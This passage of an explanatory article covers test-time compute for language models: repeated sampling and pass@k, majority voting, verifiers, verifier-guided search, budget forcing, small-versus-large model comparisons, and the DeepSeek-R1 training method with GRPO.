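# Test-time compute and reasoning models in Chinese and academic research

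## What test-time compute is, and where the work began

Test-time compute, also called inference-time compute, is the computation a language model uses to answer a question, as opposed to the computation used to train it. Language models solve more hard problems, especially in mathematics and programming, when they use more of it. Developers can train a model to use it well by writing out long reasoning before it answers, and a model trained this way is called a reasoning model. The American company OpenAI announced the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024 but did not publish its method. Chinese laboratories and university groups then developed and published their own methods. The most famous result was DeepSeek-R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025.

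### Tokens and what they cost

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Based on the text so far, the model computes a score for each token in its vocabulary. A standard formula converts the scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The same question can therefore get a different answer each time. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At a low temperature, the software nearly always picks the most likely token, while a higher temperature gives more variety.

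Every new token needs another pass through the network. Generating an answer of 10,000 tokens therefore takes at least a hundred times as much computation as generating an answer of 100, and somewhat more in practice, because each later pass has more preceding text to take in.

Longer output alone achieves little, however. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight worked examples before each question, which the model imitated by writing intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before its answer. This more than doubled the largest models' success rate on GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems. They also had the model write a row of dots instead of the reasoning, with as many dots as the necessary equation had characters. Accuracy was about the same as with no reasoning. Reasoning placed after the answer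 did not help either. So the content of the steps matters, at least for models not trained to use dots.

Prompting improved results only in models of around 100 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains of reasoning and did worse than when they answered directly, so getting a small model to reason would require training it.

### Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

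Pre-training comes first and takes the most computation. The model predicts the next token across trillions of tokens of text, and each update makes the token that actually came next a little more probable. The result is a base model, which continues text well but has no particular tendency to follow instructions. In supervised fine-tuning, the developers repeat the procedure on a much smaller set of questions with good answers, which the model learns to imitate. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers. A scoring rule grades each answer, and the update makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable.

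Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, write all of these as one formula for the direction in which training moves the model's parameters θ:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \underset{(x,\,y)}{\text{average}}\;\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t \,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here x is the question, y the answer and T its length in tokens. The last factor is the change that would make token t of the answer more probable, and g, the "gradient coefficient", sets the size and sign of that change. In supervised fine-tuning g is 1 for every token, so all tokens in the example answers get equal weight. Pre-training works the same way, with ordinary text in place of questions and answers. An intermediate method samples answers from the model and fine-tunes it on the correct ones, so g is 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong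 ones, which have no effect on training. In full reinforcement learning g depends on the answer's grade and can be negative, so the model also learns from wrong answers.

The grade can come from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of answers and a second model learns to predict their preferences. For mathematics and code, a program can do the grading at lower cost by comparing the final answer with a known one or running the code against tests. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Because it needs an automatic check, much of the work on reasoning models concerns competition mathematics and programming. The check is imperfect, since a chain of reasoning with faulty steps can still reach the right answer.

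### Three ways to spend more computation on an answer

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts the methods by whether the extra computation goes into a single chain of thought, several complete answers, or partial answers. The Game of 24 illustrates the difference. The player must combine four numbers, using each once, to make 24. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9).

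**Lengthening one chain.** Suppose the model begins with 4 + 9 = 13. That leaves 10, 13 and 13, which cannot be combined to make 24. In a short chain, the model continues anyway and ends with a wrong equation. In a longer one, it has room to try the combinations, find that none works, and start again with 13 − 9 = 4. That leaves 4, 4 and 10, and then 10 − 4 = 6 and 4 × 6 = 24. This needs no extra components, but the model must notice its own mistake.

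To **sample many complete answers**, the operator runs the model from the start a hundred times. Some runs begin with 4 + 9 and fail, while others begin with 13 − 9 and may succeed. A rule then picks one of the hundred answers.

**Searching over partial answers.** The model proposes several first steps and judges each before going further. It drops the branch that leaves 10, 13 and 13, keeps the one that leaves 4, 4 and 10, and proposes second steps from there. If a bad early judgement makes the search drop every branch that leads to a right answer, further computation can't recover it.

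In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested every method except the long self-correcting chain on 100 relatively hard puzzles of this kind, using OpenAI's GPT-4. In the tree search, GPT-4 proposed possible next equations and rated each one three times as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", and the program kept the highest-rated candidates.

| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 4% |
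| Most frequent answer among 100 chains | 9% |
| 100 chains, solved if any one is right | 49% |
| Tree search, keeping 1 candidate per step | 45% |
| Tree search, keeping 5 candidates per step | 74% |

The headline comparison, 4% against 74%, overstates the search's advantage. A few lines of code can check whether an equation equals 24, so a correct chain could have been picked out of the hundred whenever there was one, which makes 49% the fairer baseline. The search also used a lot of computation. According to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), it visited about 70 partial solutions per puzzle and made four model calls at each, or about 280 calls, though each call is shorter than a whole chain. The search probably still has a real advantage, and the error analysis suggests why. Around 60% of the single chains had already failed after the first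 step, so most of the text generated after that was wasted.

### Pass@k, majority voting and verifiers

Results with many samples depend heavily on how one counts them. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt is right. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the usual way to estimate it. Draw n attempts at a problem, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and compute

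$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

then average over problems. The fraction is the share of all possible k-sized selections that contain no correct attempt. If 50 of 200 attempts are right, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@10 comes to about 0.95. (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has 0.94 for the same example, which is the result of the tempting shortcut 1 − (1 − 0.25)¹⁰; Chen and colleagues warn that the shortcut is biased.)

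Pass@k assumes an oracle that recognises the right attempt. The same paper shows how much this assumption matters. On 164 short programming problems, a version of OpenAI's Codex model solved 37.7% with one attempt. With 100 attempts, at least one program passed the tests for 77.5% of the problems. When the experimenters had to submit one program without consulting the tests, they chose the one to which the model had assigned the highest average token probability. This method solved 44.5%, so most of the apparent gain depended on having the tests.

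Majority voting, the simplest selection rule that needs no oracle, samples many answers and returns the most frequent. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, drew 40 chains per problem from Google's PaLM model and raised its GSM8K accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%. The right answer can win with only 30% of the votes if the wrong answers are scattered. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) justifies the method this way, saying that different sound arguments lead to the same answer while errors tend to be random. If a model keeps making the same mistake, voting will select that mistake. Voting also needs answers that can match. In the Game of 24, the answer is an equation that can be written in many ways, which probably explains much of voting's poor 9% score.

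A verifier is a program or model that judges whether an answer, or a step towards it, is correct. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained one at OpenAI in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem from a version of GPT-3, labelled each by whether its final answer was correct, and trained a second model to predict the label. At test time, the second model ranked 100 new solutions and the system returned the top one. This improved accuracy about as much as a thirtyfold increase in model size would have. With a 6-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose with the number of candidates up to 400 and then began to fall, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier ranks first. The paper reports this result under the heading "Test Time Compute", three years before o1.

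Selecting the right answer from many samples is still a weak point. Hariri and colleagues sampled 80 answers per problem from each of 20 configurations of recent open models, using 120 competition problems. The median pass rate was 56% for a single attempt and 82% when at least one of the 80 answers had to be correct. A Qwen3 model from the Chinese company Alibaba had the best single-attempt score, at 75.6%. At least one of its 80 answers was correct on 91.7% of problems, but voting over all 80 reached only 78.3%. Choosing the answer with the highest average token probability gave 65.8%, which is worse than submitting a single attempt.

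### What OpenAI showed with o1, and what it withheld

Most of this earlier work left the model as it was and added computation around it. With o1, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make the model itself better at long chains of thought. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), charts accuracy on AIME, a 15-question American high-school mathematics competition, against the amount of reinforcement learning and, separately, against the time the model spends thinking. Accuracy rises in both charts, but computation is on a logarithmic scale, so each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the computation. The results drew attention because more pre-training had until then been the main way to improve a model, and laboratories now had two other quantities they could increase.

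On the 2024 exam papers, OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4o solved 12% of the questions on average. o1 solved 74% with one attempt per question, 83% with a vote among 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function picked from 1,000 attempts. OpenAI took these measurements itself, using its highest setting for thinking time. Voting helped less on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where it raised o1's score from 77.3% to 78.0%.

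OpenAI did not describe the algorithm, training data or model size. It also hid the raw chains of thought and gave users a summary written by the model. Its reasons included user experience, "competitive advantage" and a wish to monitor chains of thought that had not been trained to be presentable to users. So outsiders could not repeat the training or study the reasoning it produced.

Researchers outside OpenAI had to guess at its method. ARC Prize, which runs a benchmark of abstract puzzles, inferred that OpenAI had generated large numbers of synthetic chains of thought to train on. In *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn’t* (2025), written a week after DeepSeek published its own method, the policy analyst Dean Ball thought OpenAI's recipe was probably simple and consisted of taking a good base model, rewarding it for correct answers to hard problems and giving it room to write. In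 the autumn of 2024, nobody outside OpenAI could be sure that such a simple recipe would work without a search over partial answers or a verifier for every step.

The Chinese groups working on this question had limited access to hardware. In October 2022 the United States placed the most powerful AI chips bound for China under an export control, a government rule that restricts the sale of certain goods abroad, usually by requiring a licence. The American chipmaker Nvidia responded by making the H800, a reduced version of its H100 that it could still sell in China under the 2022 rule. Ball says the H800's performance was very close to the H100's, and DeepSeek bought a large number of these and similar chips. The United States closed this loophole in 2023.

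## Experiments that give a fixed model more compute

OpenAI did not publish its training method, but researchers elsewhere could still study how a fixed model performs when given more compute to answer. Most of these experiments date from 2024 and early 2025 and used models that are weak by present standards, so their scores are outdated. How accuracy depends on the compute budget and the method of choosing an answer is still of interest, and work from 2026 explains part of it.

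### Many attempts at the same problem

The simplest way to spend more computation is to ask again. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on any one attempt, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

With p = 0.05, the formula gives 5% for one attempt, 40.1% for ten and 99.4% for a hundred. It is exact when p is the true probability. The bias Chen and colleagues warned about comes from using an estimate of p based on a limited number of attempts.

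Pass@k rises more slowly on a whole benchmark, because p differs from problem to problem. If half the problems have p = 0.1 and the other half have p = 0, the average success rate on one attempt is again 5%, but pass@k can't exceed 50% however many attempts the model makes.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured this at a large scale. They drew 10,000 attempts per problem from two of Meta's open Llama 3 models, on math word problems, formal proofs and programming contests. They also ran DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an earlier DeepSeek model, up to 250 times on each problem in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bugs from public software projects. It fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt. With 250 attempts, at least one attempt passed the tests for 56% of the bugs, while the best system at the time fixed 43% with a single attempt. This comparison favors repeated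 sampling because the benchmark's own grading tests identify which attempts succeeded, and a developer with a new bug rarely has such tests in advance.

Coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves, rose smoothly with the number of attempts in nearly every experiment. It often grew by a similar amount with each tenfold increase in attempts. The team fitted the curves with c ≈ exp(ak^b), where c is coverage, k is the number of attempts, and a and b are constants for each model and task, though the fit was poor for some of the proofs.

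Some of the most striking gains are probably due to lucky guesses. Pythia-160M, a tiny research model, went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, when given 10,000 tries at each. Many of these problems have short numerical answers, which a model could guess in that many tries. On the programming contests, where a guess can't pass the tests, no Pythia model solved anything in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues instead suggest that those models failed because their training data contained little code. They did read 105 chains of thought that had led to correct answers and found over 90% of them sound, but these came from a much stronger model on the easier GSM8K problems.

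Automatic tests can also be wrong. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same fix. For 35 of 122 contest problems, the tests rejected solutions that the dataset lists as correct.

### Why voting stops helping

Most mathematics questions have no test to run, so some method has to choose among the attempts. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts on MATH, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. Brown and colleagues tried choosing answers by majority voting, a learned scoring model and a combination of the two. The largest improvement in accuracy from any of these methods over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

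Voting stops improving accuracy because extra votes make the model's most common answer more likely to win, even when that answer is wrong. If a model gives the right answer to a problem 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, a majority vote among 11 attempts is right about 25% of the time, and a vote among 101 only about 2%. Yet the chance that the right answer appears at least once among the 11 attempts is 99.6%.

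Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) proved in *Inference Scaling Laws* that as the number of samples grows, the accuracy of majority voting approaches the share of problems on which the right answer is the model's most probable answer. An answer's probability is the sum over all the chains of thought that lead to it. Accuracy approaches this limit exponentially fast, so extra samples soon add little.

A verifier can raise this ceiling through weighted voting, which counts each attempt in proportion to the score the verifier gives it. If right answers in the example score 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.5, the right answer wins with a weight of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 against 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. Wu and colleagues show that the ceiling rises, roughly, whenever the verifier is better than random. But for the right answer to win in a case like this one, the verifier has to be a good deal better than random,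 because the model gives the wrong answer more often.

Selection rules are hard to compare when every group samples its own answers. Hariri and colleagues released all 1,403,520 attempts from their experiments in competition mathematics and graduate-level knowledge, so others can compare rules on the same answers. They also point out that a better rule for choosing among finished attempts saves no computation, and that only stopping early does.

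### When an imperfect score makes results worse

Cobbe and colleagues used best-of-N sampling, which returns the highest-scoring of N answers, and found that accuracy fell beyond 400 candidates. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) works out when accuracy will fall. Best-of-N succeeds only if the highest-scoring right answer outscores the highest-scoring wrong one. With many samples, both scores are extreme values, so success depends increasingly on how far each group's scores spread upwards rather than on their averages.

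Suppose the scores of right answers follow a bell curve with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers one with μ_w and σ_w. The highest of n draws from a bell curve lies roughly at μ + σ√(2 ln n). If right answers score better on average but wrong answers vary more, the wrong ones catch up at about

$$n^{*} = \exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

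Suppose the verifier's scores have mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for right answers, and mean 0 and standard deviation 1.3 for wrong answers. The crossover then comes at about 260 samples, or at about 7 if the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5. In both cases the verifier is useful for a few samples and harmful for very many, and in the limit it always picks a wrong answer. The formula gives a rough scale, not the exact best number of samples, and it ignores what share of the answers are right.

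Yano and colleagues propose a way to stop in time without knowing which answers are right. Their software fits two bell curves to the scores, assumes that the higher one belongs to the right answers, and computes the crossover on that basis. The weak point is the assumption, which fails whenever the verifier scores wrong answers higher on average.

The analysis by Yano and colleagues also casts doubt on the rival method in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (Li, Qian and Mou, 2026). The method uses a small number of samples to predict the best score that a partial solution could reach, then spends the rest of the budget on the most promising one. It obtains higher scores than best-of-N for the same computation. But with a large budget, the prediction favours partial solutions whose scores vary widely. By Yano and colleagues' account, wide variation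 allows wrong answers to be selected, so the higher scores may not mean more correct answers.

### Verifiers that guide a search

A process reward model is a verifier that judges each step of a solution, and it can guide a search over partial answers. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, trained one for a version of Google's PaLM 2 without human labels. From each step of a sample solution, they had the model finish the problem repeatedly, and the verifier learned to predict how often the model would reach the right answer.

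The study compared search methods on 500 MATH problems, with budgets of up to 256 solutions. In one version of beam search, the program draws N first steps, keeps the quarter that the verifier scores highest, draws four continuations of each, and repeats until the solutions are complete. This clearly beat best-of-N at small budgets, but its advantage shrank as the budget grew, and it often ended up doing worse. A method that also simulated a few steps ahead before scoring did worse still with the same compute. Some of the winning solutions had only one or two steps, and others ended in empty repetition, because the search had found text that the verifier scored highly without good reason.

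The averages hide large differences between easy and hard problems. Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five equal groups by how often the model solved them in a single attempt. On the two easiest groups, beam search got worse as the budget grew. On the next two, it consistently beat best-of-N. On the hardest group, no method made much progress.

They also fine-tuned the model to revise its own answers, using sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a right one. Accuracy rose with each revision, but the model turned about 38% of its right answers into wrong ones at the next revision, so the system still needed a vote or a verifier to choose from the sequence. Accuracy on easy problems was highest when all the compute went to successive revisions, while harder problems needed a mix of revisions and new attempts.

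The team could match or beat best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the computation, for example 64 samples instead of 256, by choosing the best method for each difficulty group. This fourfold reduction became the headline result, but it excludes the computation used to measure difficulty, which took 2,048 samples per problem. The figure is better read as the reduction possible if difficulty were already known.

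*What If We Allocate Test-Time Compute Adaptively?* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) replaced the difficulty measurement with prompts for the model to choose a strategy and a budget. A process verifier then picks the best of ten runs. This raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 43.8% to 65.4% on MATH-500, the set of 500 test problems that Snell and colleagues had used. On AIME 2024, the reported scores rose from 3.3% to 10% for Llama and from 6.67% to 13.3% for a Qwen model, but each gain is two extra problems out of 30, in a single run. Scores improved less on the hardest MATH-500 problems, where the verifier is less reliable.

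Verifiers often fail to transfer from one model to another. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Tsinghua University, tested several open process verifiers with models that hadn't produced the verifiers' training data. Search using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did worse than majority voting with two families of verifiers, but kept improving as the budget grew with two others, from the Chinese companies Skywork and Alibaba. One of the poor verifiers gave high scores to short solutions even when they were wrong. The best method also depended on the size of the model. Small models gained most from checking every step, while best-of-N worked best for 72-billion-parameter models at every level of difficulty.

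*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025), a larger comparison that generated over 30 billion tokens with eight open models, similarly found that no strategy was best in every case. For a given type of model, though, the best available strategy performed better as the compute budget grew.

### Making one chain longer or shorter

Unlike all of these methods, the s1 project needed no extra machinery around the model. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues at Stanford University and elsewhere, who published it in early 2025, fine-tuned an existing model on just 1,000 worked examples of long reasoning, then controlled how long it thought with a method they called budget forcing. To shorten the reasoning, the software inserts the marker that ends it, which forces the model to answer. To lengthen it, the software suppresses that marker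 and adds a word such as "Wait", after which the model often rechecks its work.

This lets an experimenter set the length of a single chain, much as they would set the number of samples. It also takes little compute, but the model has to detect its own mistakes, as with any single chain.

Training on the 1,000 examples changed the model, so it belongs with other attempts to train reasoning on very little data, such as LIMO. Only the budget forcing, which varied the thinking time of the fixed model afterwards, is an experiment on test-time compute.

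### Training on the vote

Test-time reinforcement learning also changes the model while it is being tested. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes test-time scaling, which leaves no lasting change in the model, from test-time learning, which does, and places this method where the two overlap. The model gets the test questions without their answers and samples many attempts at each one. The method treats the majority answer as correct and rewards the attempts that match it.

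*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) reports results for five models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. In each round, the model generates 64 answers for the vote and trains on 32 of them. On MATH-500, Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B's score rose from 32.7% to 73.0%, and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's rose from 4.4% to 40.0%.

Qwen-3-4B went from 0% to 36.4% on AIME 2024 after training on unlabelled questions. A vote can't find the right answer if the model never gives it, so this gain needs an explanation. The experiments allowed only 2,560 tokens per answer, which is very short for a model that reasons at length. Many of the early attempts probably hit this limit or gave their answer in a form that the grader missed, and part of what the model learned was probably to finish within the limit.

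The danger, as in the voting example, is that the most frequent answer may be wrong. Training then rewards that answer, so it becomes more frequent and wins the next vote by a larger margin. Liao and colleagues reduce this risk by having a second model turn each attempt's calculations into a short program and run it. Attempts whose answer matches the program's output count for more in the vote. This raised the AIME score of Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B from 15.8% to 20.8%. On MATH-500, the gain over plain voting was at most about two percentage points, which is within the variation between runs for most of the models.

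### Small models against large ones

If computation at test time can make up for a smaller model, developers could train less and spend more on answering. The simplest evidence for this is a comparison of prices. Brown and colleagues ran three models on SWE-bench Lite with the same software around them, at the prices of mid-2024:

| Model | Attempts per bug | Bugs fixed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
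| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.62% | $10.80 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.00% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.70% | $51 |

The cheap model does better, again when the grading tests are used to select from its five attempts. With the same amount of compute, the 8-billion-parameter Llama had higher coverage than the 70-billion-parameter one on word problems and proofs, but the larger model nearly always had higher coverage on programming contests.

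Wu and colleagues compared two sizes of Llemma, an open model for mathematics, using a tree search that generates more continuations of partial solutions with higher verifier scores. With this search, the 7-billion-parameter model beat the 34-billion-parameter model, which used majority voting, at every compute budget they tested.

Liu and colleagues make the boldest claims. Using the best strategy for each case and budgets that mostly ranged from 4 to 256 samples, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on MATH-500, and a 3-billion-parameter model beat it on both MATH-500 and AIME 2024. These results are less surprising than they sound because the large models answered with a single chain of thought, while the small ones had many attempts and a verifier. The verifiers had between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters, so a "1B" system can include a second model many times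 its size. Liu and colleagues also claim that a 7-billion-parameter model beat o1 and DeepSeek-R1 on both benchmarks, but the caption of their opening chart limits the win over R1 to AIME. That model had already learned from R1's output, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary small model can beat a reasoning model.

Snell and colleagues made the fairest comparison, because they counted the cost of training. They matched their model against one about 14 times larger and gave it enough extra computation at test time to use up the difference. Training takes roughly 6 operations per parameter per token, and answering takes 2. If M is the ratio of the models' sizes, the small model can therefore multiply its answering budget by

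$$M + 3\,\frac{D_{\text{pretrain}}}{D_{\text{inference}}}\,(M-1)$$

where the two D's are the numbers of tokens in pre-training and in all the answers the model will ever give. If a model answers few questions, the saving on training pays for a great deal of thinking about each. With 0.16 answer tokens for every training token, the small model can use about 258 times as much computation per question. With 22 answer tokens for every training token, as in a popular product, it can use only about 16 times as much.

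The small model generally did better on easy and medium problems, and when it had few questions to answer. The larger model usually did better on hard problems, or when there were many questions. The larger model gave only one answer per question, so even this comparison is somewhat biased towards test-time compute.

These experiments can measure how much a given model gains from each additional unit of compute, and how much of that gain depends on the verifier. But when a problem's p is close to zero, sampling and search are unlikely to find a correct answer, and the results don't show how to raise p. Making the model itself reason better requires training. Researchers later used pass@k to test whether reinforcement learning raises p.

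## DeepSeek-R1: the published training method

DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to make its model solve hard problems more often. It released the model in January 2025 with a paper describing the method, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version in September 2025, and the team then expanded the original paper to match it.

The paper covers two models. R1-Zero learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. R1, the model that DeepSeek offered to users, went through two rounds of supervised fine-tuning and two of reinforcement learning. Both started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which DeepSeek pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of mostly Chinese and English text. V3-Base is a mixture-of-experts model, a network that uses only some of its parameters for each token, in this case 37 billion of 671 billion.

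### How GRPO works

DeepSeek researchers introduced their reinforcement learning algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in 2024. They wanted an algorithm that needed fewer computing resources than Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the usual choice for language models.

For each question, the model writes a group of G attempts, and a scoring rule gives each attempt i a reward r. GRPO compares each reward with those of the other attempts in the group:

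$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}, \qquad \bar r = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j - \bar r)^2}$$

Here r̄ is the group's mean reward and σ is the standard deviation of its rewards. The result, A, is called the advantage. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts and 4 are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of about −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the four right attempts more probable and those of the twelve wrong ones less probable. In the general formula for training, the advantage takes the place of the gradient coefficient g.

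A correct attempt gets a larger advantage when fewer of the other attempts are correct. If only one of the 16 is right, its advantage is about +3.87. If all 16 are right, or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that question. A model that solves a question 5% of the time has about a 56% chance of getting at least one right answer in 16 attempts. At a success rate of 0.1%, that chance falls to under 2%. The method therefore needs a base model that already solves some of the training questions occasionally.

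The full objective, which training tries to increase, adds two restraints on how fast the model changes:

$$J(\theta) = \underset{q,\;o_1,\dots,o_G}{\text{average}}\;\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_i\Big]$$

$$\rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i \mid q)}, \qquad D_i = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)} - 1$$

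Here q is the question, o an attempt, and π the probability that a version of the model assigns to that attempt.

**The ratio ρ** is the attempt's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. The two models differ after the first update because DeepSeek generated 8,192 attempts at a time and used them for 16 successive updates. The ratio starts at 1 and grows as the attempt becomes more probable.

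**Clipping** limits how far one set of attempts can move the model. Once a right attempt's ratio exceeds 1 + ε, making that attempt more probable no longer raises the objective. DeepSeek set ε to 10 in R1's first reinforcement learning stage, while PPO users often choose about 0.2. With ε at 10, the limits are −9 and 11, and only the upper one has any effect because a ratio of probabilities can't be negative. Guo and colleagues warn that a low ε can discard the updates from many tokens and hurt performance, while a high ε can make training unstable.

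**The penalty D** discourages the model from drifting from a reference model, an earlier copy of itself. It is zero when both models assign the same probability to the attempt and positive otherwise. DeepSeek gave the penalty a very small weight (β = 0.001) and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, so the model could still move far from its starting point.

PPO also uses advantages and clipping, but it calculates the advantage using a value model, a second network that is usually about as large as the model being trained. The value model takes an unfinished answer and predicts its eventual reward. This requires a lot of memory and computation, and the prediction is difficult when only the final answer earns a reward. Long chains of thought make it harder, because the model being trained may later contradict what it has written so far. GRPO replaces this prediction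 with the group's average reward. The drawback is that every token in an attempt gets the same credit, including mistakes in a chain that eventually reached the right answer.

PPO also usually applies the drift penalty at every token. These penalties add up, which may discourage long answers. GRPO instead puts the penalty directly into the objective.

DeepSeek compared PPO and GRPO on the MATH problems, using a small model with 2.4 billion active parameters. PPO did considerably worse at the common default for λ, a setting that controls how much it relies on the value model's predictions. It nearly matched GRPO when the team raised λ to 1, which minimizes that reliance. GRPO's main advantages are therefore that it needs less compute and less tuning.

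### R1-Zero: reinforcement learning alone

Developers usually fine-tune a model on worked examples before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped this step for R1-Zero because the team suspected that human examples would limit the kinds of reasoning the model could discover. Human solutions often leave out the checking and backtracking that led to them. The team's only guidance was a short template with instructions to write the reasoning between one pair of markers and the answer between another.

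The reward came from two equally weighted rules. The accuracy rule automatically checked the answer, and the format rule checked that the reasoning was between the right markers. Once all the attempts in a group follow the format, they receive the same format reward, so it no longer affects the advantage.

The paper lists about 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming contest problems, 8,000 software bugs to fix, 22,000 science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles for reinforcement learning. The team left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically. The science questions are multiple choice with four to eight options, so a lucky guess earns the full reward.

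Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, or about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps. R1-Zero's average success rate on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and majority voting raised it to 86.7%. On the hardest of the five difficulty levels in MATH, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

The answers also grew much longer, although DeepSeek did not directly reward length. At step 8,200, DeepSeek raised the limit on each attempt from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both accuracy and average length jumped. This suggests that the old limit had been cutting off attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. The paper does not include a run that kept the old limit, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

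Guo and colleagues also counted words such as "mistake", "verify" and "check" in the model's reasoning. These became five to seven times as frequent during training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. The paper calls this an "aha moment" and treats it as a sign that the model was developing by itself. However, this increase came close to the change in the length limit, and other groups have since tested whether such behaviour is new or was already present in base models.

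The base model's training data certainly included examples of reasoning. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately include OpenAI's output in the last phase of pre-training, but acknowledges that its web data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. To address this, the team applied the same kind of training to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, a month before o1. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's fine-tuned version. Traces of o1's reasoning therefore can't explain the whole effect of the training.

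That result seems to conflict with the paper's early experiments, in which a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model showed no meaningful improvement on AIME. Both models tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Only models of 32 billion parameters or more showed clear gains, and the paper concludes that the method needs a large base model. Qwen2-Math-7B is small but specialises in mathematics, so the base model's prior training probably matters as much as its size.

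### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. The model was also poor at tasks such as writing, which its training had not covered. DeepSeek dealt with these problems in four stages.

1. **Cold start.** The team collected correct and readable R1-Zero solutions to thousands of questions. Human annotators rewrote some in a conversational style, and a language model used these as examples to rewrite more, which people then checked. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on the result.
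2. **First reinforcement learning stage.** The settings were much the same as for R1-Zero, with an added reward for the share of words in the intended language. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, this reward kept the language consistent at a small cost in coding performance.
3. **Fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples.** The model from the previous stage answered a large set of reasoning questions several times each, and the team kept correct, readable answers. This gave about 600,000 samples. Another 200,000 covered writing, factual questions, translation and other general tasks.
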